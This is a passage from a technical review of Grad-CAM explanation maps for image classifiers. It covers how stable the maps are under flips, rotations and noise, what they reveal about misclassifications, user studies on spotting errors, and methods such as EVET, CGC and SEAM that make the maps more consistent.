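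On medical images, the result for ViT-Base was worse. Grad-CAM was the least stable of the eleven methods on eight of the ten collections, with the highest sensitivity. On skin lesions its sensitivity was 0.980, and the next highest value was 0.242. Grad-CAM still had the best overall rank on ViT-Base because it did well on several of the other five measures, which concern faithfulness and localisation. A practitioner who chose it by overall rank could easily miss this instability.

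Some of the values for other methods look doubtful. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records the effect on the prediction, has a sensitivity of 0.000 on ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to its deterministic sliding window, but adding noise changes the image, so the map should still change at least a little. The average ranks also differ between the main paper and the supplement, which give 2.67 and 4.50 respectively for Grad-CAM on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

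### Why Grad-CAM can come first and still be inconsistent

Much of the disagreement comes from how the measures treat broad, smooth maps. Correlation and SSIM give these maps high scores because a wide hot spot that moves slightly still covers most of the same area. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the 7-by-7 grid filters out small disturbances before they can change how regions rank. The general area of the hot spot is stable, but its exact peak can still move.

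A distance like the one in Kowsar and colleagues' formula can penalise the same smoothness. Suppose noise raises every highlighted pixel by 0.1. If a map highlights 100 pixels, the ordinary Euclidean distance between the original and noisy versions is 1. If it highlights 10,000 pixels, the distance is 10, although each pixel changes by the same amount. The published averages all lie between 0 and 1, so the calculation probably included further scaling, which may reduce this effect. The formula also uses the largest change instead of the average, so one bad case among several noisy copies decides an image's score.

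Even two SSIM scores may not be comparable, because papers use different constants in the formula. Daroya and colleagues use 0.01 and 0.03, while Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use the squares, 0.0001 and 0.0009. For two unrelated maps with equal averages and a variance of 0.01 each, the larger constants give an SSIM of 0.60 and the smaller ones give 0.04. Sparse maps, which have low variance, can therefore score as much more similar with the larger constants.

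Leaving out images whose predictions changed can also raise the average similarity. Suppose that 31 of 100 rotated images keep their prediction and their maps have an average similarity of 0.9, while the other 69 average 0.5. The average is 0.9 if the study excludes changed predictions and 0.62 if it includes them. A user who wants to know how often a rotated image will produce a familiar map needs the 0.62 figure.

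Combined scores are another source of conflict. In *COSE*, Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ by 10 points overall, and on ResNet-50 it led on all five collections. Sarkar and colleagues tested the same network with noise, blur and compression and found Grad-CAM++ slightly ahead. Both studies give higher scores to maps that stay the same when the prediction does and change when it changes, but only *COSE* also compares different stages of training. In one example in its supplement, the map from a network 30% of the way through training differed from the final map by only 0.10 for Grad-CAM++, compared with 0.26 for Grad-CAM. A method can lose many points for such small differences without being any less stable under flips.

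Grad-CAM's first place among seven methods shows only that the other six did worse, and several of those produce maps with pixel-level noise. Whether Grad-CAM is consistent enough depends on its use. If an engineer wants to know whether a network relies on the bird or the branch, a map with a correlation of 0.93 may be good enough. A doctor who reads the brightest spot as the site of a lesion needs the peak to stay in place, and a high correlation does not guarantee that.

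The table sets the five studies with new results side by side.

| Study | Methods | Transformations | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *COSE* | Grad-CAM and six others | Flips, rotations of up to 135 degrees, shifts, photometric changes | Harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, from SSIM | Grad-CAM first with 64.66%, but 44.01% for ResNet-50 on birds |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | Grad-CAM and three others | 15-degree rotation, shift, brightness, noise, JPEG compression, without realignment | SSIM, Spearman correlation and IoU of the 100 highest values | Grad-CAM first; 0.885, 0.93 and 0.314 on ImageNet |
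| Tětková and Hansen | Eight others, without Grad-CAM | Rotation, scaling, shifts, brightness, hue, saturation | Stability of maps divided by stability of predictions | No result for Grad-CAM; 0.126 to 0.819 for rotation, 0.330 to 1.005 for brightness |
| Kanamugire and Djoumessi | Grad-CAM | Two kinds of noise, blur | Spearman correlation | Above 0.9 under mild damage, lower as damage grows |
| Kowsar and colleagues | Grad-CAM and ten others | Small disturbances such as noise | Largest change in the map; lower is better | On ImageNet, 0.575 for ResNet-50 (10th of 11), 0.400 for ViT-Base, 0.299 for CLIP |

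## What does the map show when the model misclassifies the image?

A Grad-CAM map shows which regions support a class score, whether or not the class is correct, so the map of a misclassified image has the same colours and smooth hot spots as any other. If the network misclassifies the original photograph, there is no correct prediction to compare with, but a researcher can usefully compare the maps of two classes. If the network misclassifies only a flipped or rotated copy, the researcher can also compare the copy with the correctly classified original.

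### Errors that appear after a transformation

Harmless changes to an image can alter a model's diagnosis. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained networks to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The networks did about as well as dermatologists on standard measures, but some of their predictions changed when the researchers rotated the test photographs, flipped them left to right, or changed their brightness or contrast. This happened for 16 of 101 lesions photographed for remote diagnosis, and for 6.5% to 22% of lesions depending on the test set.

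Training had already included such transformations. Averaging the predictions for several altered copies of each image did not help the network distinguish melanomas from moles either. Real repeat photographs caused even more problems. Clinic staff had photographed 79 lesions more than once, and 24 of these received inconsistent predictions. These figures come only from SE-ResNet-50 networks, and newer networks may do better or worse.

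Young and colleagues did not draw heatmaps, but their results suggest that many such errors need not change the map much. On the set of 101 lesions, a melanoma probability above 20.9% counted as positive. Across three test sets, the median change in probability after a transformation was only 1.4 percentage points. A lesion that goes from 20% to 22% gets a new label although the network's response has hardly changed. In that case, an almost identical map would be accurate, even though *COSE*'s sensitivity score would penalise it.

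Other errors come with a visibly different map. *COSE* shows Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 for a photograph of a flamingo and two transformed copies. The network labels the original and one copy correctly, and their maps are similar. It labels the other copy "ibis", and the map for that copy emphasises a different region.

Daroya and colleagues use the flamingo to illustrate how a map should change when the model's decision changes. But the last map is both from a different image and for a different class. As with the husky and the wolf in earlier sections, a "flamingo" map of the misclassified copy would help separate the two effects.

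### Maps for the predicted class and the true class

When the network misclassifies the original image, a map for the predicted class shows which region supported the wrong answer. A map for the true class shows which regions, if any, supported the right answer. Suppose a photograph labelled "desk" shows a desk with a lamp, and the network predicts "lamp". If the "lamp" map highlights the lamp and the "desk" map highlights the desk, the network probably recognised both objects and the label named only one. If the "lamp" map highlights a bright window, the network may have mistaken the window for a lamp.

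Selvaraju and colleagues collected ImageNet images that VGG-16 had misclassified and drew maps for both the correct and the predicted class. They used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map to add fine detail. The paper shows four examples. In two, the correct class was not the network's top prediction, and in the other two it was not among the top five. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that some failures came from ambiguities in ImageNet, and that predictions which looked unreasonable had reasonable explanations.

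Four selected examples can show that such explanations exist, but not how common they are. Crisp outlines in a Guided Grad-CAM picture may also reflect the photograph more than how the network classified it, because Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image. Once a viewer knows that the network predicted "lamp", almost any bright patch can seem to explain it. Covering the patch and checking whether the "lamp" score falls would be a better test.

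A map for the true class can be misleading on its own, because it can highlight the right object even when the network gives that class almost no probability, as in the "airliner" example in the first section. In everyday use, nobody knows the true class, so the user can draw maps for the predicted class and perhaps the runner-up, but can't tell which class is correct.

### Why an error may barely move the map

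Even when someone draws both maps, they may look the same. In networks with a single linear layer at the end, such as ResNet-50, the channel weights are the class weights divided by $Z$, as shown earlier. Only these weights differ between two classes $c$ and $d$, so before the ReLU their maps differ at each cell by

$$M^c_{ij} - M^d_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k (w^c_k - w^d_k)\,A^k_{ij}$$

If the two classes have nearly the same weights, their maps differ little at every point and highlight the same region. The network can still choose the wrong class, since that class needs only a slightly higher score.

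*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares Grad-CAM maps for two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. For a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, the maps for the two species were nearly identical and concentrated on the body. The blue body raises the scores for both species, so it appears in both maps even though it doesn't help distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on three image collections and compared the weights of every pair of classes. Most pairs had weights with little in common, but a typical class had at least a few others with very similar weights.

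An invented example shows how such maps can fail to reveal an error. A network has two channels, one for blue feathers and one for the Blue Grosbeak's wing markings. Each feature map has four cells, for the body, head, wing and background. As in the earlier head-and-tail example, the network adds up the cells and has no biases. The class weights for the Blue Grosbeak are 1 for blue feathers and 0.5 for wing markings, and those for the Grandala are 1.1 and 0.

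| | Body | Head | Wing | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers (feature map) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Wing markings (feature map) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Map for Blue Grosbeak | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Map for Grandala | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Blue Grosbeak minus Grandala | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

The totals are the class scores, so the network misclassifies the Blue Grosbeak as a Grandala by a margin of 0.1. After rescaling, the map for the correct species is 1, 0.67, 0.5, 0 and the map for the wrong one is 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, a correlation of 0.98. Suppose that the network also adds a bias of 0.2 to the Blue Grosbeak score, and that a small rotation weakens the response to the wing markings from 1 to 0.7. The Blue Grosbeak's score would fall from 6.7 to 6.55 while the Grandala's stayed at 6.6, so the label would change from right to wrong, but the body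 would still be the brightest cell.

The last row of the table is more useful for finding the cause. Only the wing favours the Blue Grosbeak, and the body and head together outweigh it. Finer-CAM draws a map of this kind by taking the gradient of a difference between two scores, $y^c - \gamma y^d$, instead of a single score. The channel weights become

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k$$

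where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. At $\gamma = 0$ the result is an ordinary Grad-CAM map. At 0.6, the default in *Finer-CAM*, the wing's value in the rescaled map for the Blue Grosbeak rises from 0.5 to 0.82. At 1, the wing is the only cell left after the ReLU. The subtraction has to come before the ReLU, and Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting two finished maps gave noisy results.

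Finer-CAM averages the weights from comparisons with the three most similar classes. To test it, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels with the highest values and measured how much more the probability of the target class fell than that of its closest rival. On a collection of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.192 for Finer-CAM and 0.174 for Grad-CAM. On 200 other bird classes, it was 0.112 and 0.101. The gains are modest, and the measure favours maps built from a comparison with a rival class. The methods performed almost the same on a standard test that tracks only the target class as more pixels are removed.

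Zhang and colleagues did not report results for misclassified images separately, so their averages don't show how well Finer-CAM explains errors. A difference map can also hide a cause that both classes share. In one of their examples, Finer-CAM suppressed the beach behind a bird because the compared species had a similar background. The resulting map shows the bird more clearly, but an engineer checking whether the network relies on beaches would also need the ordinary map.

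Some errors change the map considerably, because classes with very different weights can produce very different maps. An extreme case is a network with only one output, such as a melanoma score. Reversing the sign of its gradients gives a map of the evidence against melanoma, which cannot overlap with the original map because any cell that is positive in one is zero in the other. Selvaraju and colleagues use the same reversal to find regions whose removal would make a network more confident in a class. In networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, the channel weights also vary from image to image, so even similar classes may produce different maps.

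### Can people spot errors from the maps?

The best evidence that maps help people find errors comes from examining many mistakes together. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The model did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy was 90% on a more balanced test set.

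Accuracy rose after the researchers changed the training data, which supports their diagnosis. Most heatmap studies offer less evidence than this. But the researchers knew the right answers and could look for a pattern among the errors. Counting errors by gender might have revealed the same bias. A doctor or birdwatcher with one photograph and one prediction doesn't know the right answer and has no set of errors to examine for a pattern.

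Selvaraju and colleagues also asked 54 online workers to rate the relative reliability of two networks, one more accurate than the other, on a scale from −2 to 2. The ratings favoured the more accurate network by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backprop alone. The test used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so it did not measure whether the maps help people catch a wrong prediction.

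Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested that ability directly, with 50 online participants in each experiment. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its heatmap and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw heatmaps for four candidate classes and picked the correct class, or the class that they thought the network had predicted. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the maps. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

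| | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Participants picked the correct class when the network was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Participants picked the correct class when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Participants picked the network's prediction when it was right | 69.2% | 48.0% |
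| Participants picked the network's prediction when it was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

With Grad-CAM, participants believed wrong bird predictions almost as often as correct ones. If half the predictions had been wrong, participants would have judged 52.6% of them correctly on birds and 57.8% on ImageNet, compared with 50% by guessing. They believed more of the wrong bird predictions with Grad-CAM than with any of the other three explanation methods, for which the share ranged from 53.6% to 62.8%.

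When participants chose among four maps for a bird the network had misread, they picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet they identified the network's own choice 53.6% of the time, so the maps did help them see what the network had decided. Participants probably took the most convincing map as a sign of the correct answer, which works only when the network is right.

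The test was arguably artificial. Real users normally see the name of the predicted class, and an expert might notice that a map for a bird with distinctive wings ignores the wings. Few participants knew much about machine learning, and the task did not require any knowledge of birds. The study also had no comparison group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much of the participants' trust came from the maps. Still, showing the correct class names on ImageNet did not help. With the names shown, participants picked the correct class 49.2% of the time when the network was right and 27.2% when it was wrong.

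Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, compared people with and without visual explanations. They gave 150 online workers an image and its correct label, and asked them to guess which wrong label the network had chosen. The explanations lowered the average accuracy of the guesses by roughly 10%. This result applies to visual explanations in general and doesn't isolate the effect of Grad-CAM.

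A map that falls on the object doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right either. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well the Grad-CAM map located the object. They note that *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), which tested Grad-CAM with users on ImageNet photographs and dog breeds, also found that automatic scores predicted human performance poorly. That study used Grad-CAM partly because, in a pilot, the maps from raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP were too noisy for people to use. So Grad-CAM maps may be among the easier ones to read and still be a poor guide to whether the prediction is right.

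### Can software flag errors from the map?

Rescaling hides a map's original strength from people viewing the finished picture, but software can still use it. Selvaraju and colleagues rejected any of a network's top five predictions if the map's highest value was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the image counted as a success, and so did placing the peak on an object that was present. Grad-CAM succeeded 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for a competing method, c-MWP. This result combines rejections with correct locations, so it does not show how many wrong predictions the threshold caught. A threshold on the class score might have caught the same ones, since strong maps and high class scores tend to occur together.

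In *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues (2025) tried to detect a larger mistake, the use of a network on the wrong kind of scan. They took one set of networks trained to judge the growth of a joint at the base of the skull and another trained to assess jaw alignment from X-rays, and gave both sets the skull-base images. For each image, they compared the Grad-CAM map with an average reference map, using seven similarity measures including IoU, SSIM and the Pearson correlation. They then trained a random forest to predict from these seven numbers whether the network suited the image.

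It was right for 87.5% of 586 maps, while always giving the more common answer would have been right for 53%. The correlation with the reference map averaged 0.40 for suitable networks (range −0.77 to 0.94) and −0.02 for unsuitable ones (range −0.79 to 0.81). These ranges overlapped so heavily that no single cut-off on the correlation could have separated the two groups well.

This is evidence that Grad-CAM maps can show when a network is being used outside its field, but not that they can show when a single diagnosis is wrong. The "suitable" label depended on the network's training data, regardless of whether its prediction was correct. The best network classified only 80% of the skull-base images correctly, so the maps labelled suitable probably included many from wrong predictions. Halimi Milani and colleagues also found methods that worked better than Grad-CAM. Comparing first-layer feature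 maps gave the right answer 99.4% of the time. Giving the classifier an extra class for unrelated images let it identify all 176 jaw X-rays in one test without a mistake.

If a shift in the map after a flip or rotation can signal an error, it would be most valuable when the prediction stays the same. When the prediction changes too, the map is hardly needed, because a label-preserving transformation leaves only one correct answer and at least one of the two predictions must be wrong. The responsiveness score that Sarkar and colleagues use measures how well map similarity identifies changed predictions, which software can detect by comparing the two labels. It does not measure whether a shift signals an error when the prediction stays the same.

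A proper test would take images whose prediction stays the same after the transformation and check whether the maps shift more when that prediction is wrong. It would also need to compare the maps with the network's confidence, which takes no extra work to record. In the malaria study by Kanamugire and Djoumessi, map similarity and confidence fell roughly together as noise increased, so the map may add little information beyond confidence.

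Checking whether the map changes when the image is flipped or rotated may expose some misclassifications and miss others. A network that gives two bird species similar scores may rely on different parts of the bird after each small rotation, so its map would move. But a network that has learned to associate beaches with gulls may highlight the same beach after every flip and give the same wrong answer each time. Young and colleagues use the category "consistently wrong" for lesions that a network misclassifies in every version of the image, and a test based on change would not detect these errors.

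When errors are uncommon, even a fairly accurate map-based alarm would produce many false warnings. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, and the alarm is right for 87.5% of both the wrong and the correct predictions, matching the accuracy that Halimi Milani and colleagues reached on their easier task. It would flag about 88 errors and about 113 correct predictions, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

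## Can the map be made more consistent?

Researchers can make Grad-CAM maps follow flips and rotations more consistently by averaging the maps from several transformed copies of an image, retraining the network so that its maps match, or building the symmetry into the network's design. Averaging does not change the network, so it can improve only the map. Retraining and redesign can change the evidence the network uses for its prediction, but a better-looking map does not prove that they have.

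### Averaging over flips and quarter turns

The simplest fix is to compute Grad-CAM maps for an image and its mirror image, flip the second map back, and average the two. Flipping the original image left to right then flips the averaged map exactly, whatever the network does. The procedure still uses the same two images, in the opposite order, so it averages the same two maps, both mirrored.

The argument extends to any complete set of flips or quarter turns, meaning a symmetry group $G$ as defined in the second section. Let $L(x)$ be the Grad-CAM map of image $x$ for a fixed class. The averaged map is

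$$\bar L(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} L(gx)$$

where $g^{-1}$ undoes the transformation $g$. Now suppose that the image has already undergone one of the transformations, $h$. Writing $g'$ for the combined transformation $gh$ gives $g^{-1} = h g'^{-1}$, and so

$$\bar L(hx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} L(ghx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g' \in G} h\, g'^{-1} L(g'x) = h \bar L(x)$$

Because the set is complete, $g'$ runs through the same transformations as $g$ in a different order. The factor $h$ can move outside the sum because rearranging the cells of several maps and then adding them gives the same result as adding the maps and then rearranging the sum. Unlike Crabbé and van der Schaar's guarantees, this one does not require the network's output to be invariant.

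All the maps must be for the same class. If the network labels the original photograph "husky" and the flipped one "wolf", the user can pick the class with the highest average score over all the copies. That class is the same whichever version of the photograph the user starts with. The guarantee does not hold for a set containing only the original and a copy rotated by 10 degrees, because the set lacks the rotation back and the rotation by 20 degrees. Each copy needs one Grad-CAM computation, so a flip takes two, quarter turns take four, and quarter turns with reflections take eight.

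For ResNet-50, averaging also corrects the sampling offset described in the third section. Matching columns of the two maps represent spots 31 pixels apart. Their average is centred halfway between those spots, in the middle of a 32-pixel square in the enlarged picture.

Averaging can make the maps consistent while hiding a real difference in what the network relies on. In the earlier head-and-tail example, a flip swapped the contributions of 1 and 0.5. The averaged map gives the head and tail 0.75 each in both photographs, which is wrong for both, because the network still relies mainly on the head in one and mainly on the tail in the other.

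Averaging would make any attribution method consistent, including a useless one. After averaging over the eight quarter turns and reflections, a method that always highlights the top left corner would highlight all four corners equally in every image and get a perfect equivariance score of 1. A consistency test that uses the same transformations as the averaging therefore doesn't measure the quality of the maps.

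### EVET

Oh, Jung and colleagues, in *EVET*, use a more elaborate average that works with any attribution method. They make seven altered copies of the image: a horizontal flip, a reduction to 0.9 of the original size, a 10-degree rotation, a shear (a slanting distortion) of 0.2, and the last three again after a flip. EVET then combines the maps as follows:

1. It computes a map for each copy and undoes the transformation.
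2. It multiplies the original image by each map, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and runs the result through the network. It discards a map if the probability of the target class is no more than 0.99 times the probability obtained with the original map.
3. It averages the remaining maps, giving more weight to those with a higher probability in step 2.
4. Where the maps agree, it pushes high values up and low values down.

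The last step uses the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the maps at each pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1. If $\hat M$ is the weighted average, the final value before rescaling is

$$M^* = \sigma \hat M + (1-\sigma)\tilde M, \qquad \tilde M = \hat M + \alpha(\hat M - 0.5)$$

with $\tilde M$ cut off at 0 and 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a pixel with an average of 0.8 rises to 0.95 if all the maps agree and to 0.89 if $\sigma$ is 0.4.

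The original and the seven copies form four pairs that differ only in whether the photograph was flipped first. If the eight maps were simply averaged, flipping the photograph horizontally would therefore flip the averaged map exactly, but the map would not follow a rotation exactly. EVET also filters and weights the maps, so even the match under flips is not guaranteed, because the network may give a masked photograph and its mirror image different probabilities.

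Oh and colleagues measured faithfulness by the average drop, which is the share of the class probability that the network loses when it receives only the highlighted parts of the image. Applying EVET to Grad-CAM lowered the average drop from 27.8% to 20.4% on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. With ResNet-50, it fell from 11.0% to 7.8% on PASCAL VOC and from 15.3% to 12.2% on MS COCO. These gains partly follow from EVET's design, since it selects and weights its maps by nearly the same quantity. The share of the map that fell on the object is a more independent check, and it rose less, from 47.5% to 50.0% on VOC and from 44.9% to 47.2% on COCO.

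EVET took about 0.13 seconds per image with Grad-CAM. Score-CAM, a related method that tests each feature map by running a masked image through the network, took 2.0 to 4.8 seconds. The two methods preserved the class probability about equally well.

For consistency itself, Oh and colleagues define a stability index:

$$\mathrm{SI} = 1 - \frac{\lVert M - M' \rVert}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $M$ is the original map, $M'$ the map of the transformed copy with the transformation undone, and $N$ the number of pixels. They report that EVET raised the index on ImageNet, both for the transformations it averages over and for others. The size of such a gain is hard to judge because even very different maps score highly. If two maps each highlight 1% of the pixels at full strength without overlapping, the index is still 0.86. Without EVET, Grad-CAM scored 0.909 on VOC and raw gradients scored 0.879, a small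 gap given how different their maps look.

### Smoothing the gradients

Another group of methods keeps a single feature map per channel and averages the gradients instead. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid the vanishing gradients that occur where the network's output levels off. It draws random reference images from the data and blends each with the input in random proportions. It computes the gradients for the blends, multiplies them by a term that depends on the difference between the input and the reference, and averages the results into new channel weights. It then applies these weights to the original image's feature maps, as Grad-CAM does.

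This design limits what smoothing can do about flips. The positions in the map come from the feature maps, and if those don't flip with the image, steadier weights cannot correct them. In ResNet-50, the gradients at the last stage are the same for every image, so averaging the gradients alone would change nothing, and any difference must come from the other term.

Buono and colleagues tested stability under small disturbances, not under flips or rotations. The table gives their stability results for VGG-16 on ImageNet, where lower values mean more stable maps. It also gives run times, which were measured on tiny photographs. LayerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell by its own gradient.

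| Method | Largest change in the map | Average change in the map | Run time relative to Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.192 | 0.15 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.27 | 20 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 0.194 | 0.15 | 19 |

Expected Grad-CAM was more stable than Grad-CAM, but on these two measures it was no more stable than Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, which take a small fraction of the time. Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages over noisy copies of the image but was less stable than plain Grad-CAM, so smoothing does not guarantee stability, even against noise.

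The results for Integrated Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Ablation-CAM look doubtful. All three methods score exactly 1.00 on both measures of change. Buono and colleagues excluded them from another stability test because slight disturbances produced maps of zeros, so the scores of 1.00 may come from empty maps.

### Training on composite images

Inconsistent maps may come from the network as well as the attribution method, so some methods retrain the network. Wider augmentation, such as training with more flips and rotations, did not stabilise the maps that Tětková and Hansen tested. The methods below instead add a penalty for mismatched maps to the usual classification loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

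Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021), in *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*, built their penalty around background objects. If most training photographs of fish show someone holding the fish, a network may learn to recognise the hand. They placed each training image in a random cell of a 2 by 2 grid and filled the other three cells with images from other classes. The map for "fish" should look the same as for the single image and should be zero in the other three cells. The loss for an image $x$ with class $y$ is

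$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\, \lVert g_c - \tilde g_c \rVert_1$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $g_c$ the map of the composite image, and $\tilde g_c$ the map of the single image surrounded by zeros. Both maps add up to 1, and the last term sums the absolute differences between them. The constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Since the maps already contain gradients, training needs gradients of gradients, which take extra time and memory.

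For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share of the map in the three unrelated cells fell from 21.48% to 7.43%. In ordinary photographs, the share inside the object's bounding box rose from 54.78% to 59.42%, but accuracy fell from 76.13% to 74.40%. The test with unrelated cells moves an image to another part of a larger picture and changes its surroundings, so it is closer to a shift than to a flip or rotation. Pillai and Pirsiavash did not test flips or rotations.

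### The contrastive loss of CGC

Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, apply the idea to flips, crops and changes of scale. Their method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), trains the network so that the map of a transformed image resembles the transformed map of the original, and differs from the maps of other images. For image $x_i$ in a batch of $n$ images, the penalty is

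$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_i(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_j(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

- $T_i$ is the random transformation chosen for image $i$.
- $g_i$ computes the Grad-CAM map for the class that the network ranks first on the untransformed image $i$. Keeping that class for both maps stops a changed prediction from disturbing the comparison.
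- $T_i(g_i(x_i))$ is the original map after the transformation, which serves as the target.
- $g_i(T_i(x_i))$ is the map that the network actually produces for the transformed image. The numerator grows as this map approaches the target.
- The sum in the denominator includes the maps $g_j(T_j(x_j))$ of all the other images, so the penalty also falls when these look less like the target.
- $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

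The total loss is $L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \sum_i L_i$. The penalty does not use the correct labels, so training can also use unlabelled images.

The other images are there to stop the network from making every pair of maps match by spreading its heatmap evenly over every image, since an even map looks the same after any flip. When Pillai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 version that rewarded only the match, 39.84% of the map fell inside the object's box, compared with 54.77% for the ordinary network and 71.75% for full CGC.

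On unseen ImageNet photographs, in batches of 32, the penalty was 3.15 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 2.64 after CGC training. The penalty would be $\ln 32$, or 3.47, if a map resembled its match no more than it resembled the other 31 maps, and 1.65 if it matched perfectly and had no overlap with the others. If all 31 other maps were equally similar to the target, the reported values would mean that the target's cosine similarity to its match exceeded its similarity to the others by 0.16 for the ordinary model and 0.43 after CGC training. This gap grows when matching maps become more alike, but also when hot spots shrink and unrelated maps overlap less, so a lower penalty does not by itself show that the maps are more consistent.

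Accuracy fell from 76.13% to 74.60% for ResNet-50 and from 69.76% to 66.37% for ResNet-18. ResNet-18's loss depended little on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. Its accuracy was already down to 66.97% at $\lambda = 0.01$, which suggests that some other difference in training contributed. Too strong a penalty is also counterproductive. At $\lambda = 2$, ResNet-18 had 52.60% of its map inside the box, compared with 54.47% for the ordinary network.

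On datasets with very similar classes, accuracy rose instead, from 80.09% to 81.49% for birds and from 83.65% to 85.72% for aircraft. Training ResNet-50 took about 100 hours on two GPUs, compared with 70 for ordinary training. The ordinary networks were also trained on images with the same kinds of transformation, so augmentation alone does not explain the difference in the maps.

Retraining improved the maps for some photographs and worsened them for others. For "volleyball", the ordinary network's map covered the players, while the retrained network's map covered the ball. For "dogsled", the ordinary network's map correctly covered the sled, but the retrained network's map covered the dog. On brain scans, CGC training moved the maps towards the tumours, but Akter and colleagues did not measure whether the maps had become more consistent.

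### Equivariant maps for outlining objects

Researchers in weakly supervised segmentation, who train networks to outline objects, wanted consistent maps for a different reason. Their training images have labels such as "cow" but no outlines, so they use the network's class activation maps as rough outlines. *Self-supervised Scale Equivariant Network for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2019) observes that these maps are usually not equivariant and adds a training constraint for changes of scale. In *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present a method called SEAM, which extends the constraint to other transformations such as flips and rotations.

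SEAM runs the original and the transformed image through two branches with identical weights. Its basic penalty is the total difference between the two maps after alignment:

$$L_{\mathrm{ER}} = \lVert A(\hat y^{\,o}) - \hat y^{\,t} \rVert_1$$

$A$ is the transformation, $\hat y^{\,o}$ the map of the original image and $\hat y^{\,t}$ the map of the transformed one. A further module refines each map by replacing every cell's value with an average over cells that have similar features. When Wang and colleagues compared the two refined maps directly, training soon collapsed, and the network assigned every pixel to the same class. They avoided this by comparing the refined map of each image with the unrefined map of the other. As in CGC, rewarding agreement worked only with some protection against a trivial solution.

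They scored the outlines by mean IoU, the overlap with hand-drawn outlines averaged over the classes. On the PASCAL VOC training images, the basic penalty raised mean IoU from 47.43% to 49.90%. The refinement module produced most of the gain, raising it to 55.08%, and concentrating training on the hardest pixels brought it to 55.41%. These scores measure how well the map covers the whole object, which is useful for segmentation but not necessarily for explanation. If a network recognises a cow by its head, a map that covers the entire cow would score higher but explain the decision less accurately.

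SEAM uses CAM, which is equivalent to Grad-CAM in the kind of network SEAM uses. Wang and colleagues also combined maps from flipped and resized copies of each image to produce the final outlines, so their system uses averaging as well as retraining.

### Matching the order of evidence

Jiao and colleagues argue that matching Grad-CAM maps is the wrong target, because two maps can agree while the network relies on different evidence. They use a search method called LIMA to find the important regions. During training, LIMA divides the image into 16 regions and adds them to a black picture one at a time, each time choosing the region that most improves a score based on the network's output. The search stops when the visible regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7.

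The order in which LIMA picks the regions becomes the training target for a transformed copy. Suppose it chooses a dog's snout first and then an ear. On the flipped photograph, the mirrored snout should score higher than every other region in the first step, and the mirrored ear in the second. For each competing region $r$, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q(r) - q(r^*) + \delta\big)$$

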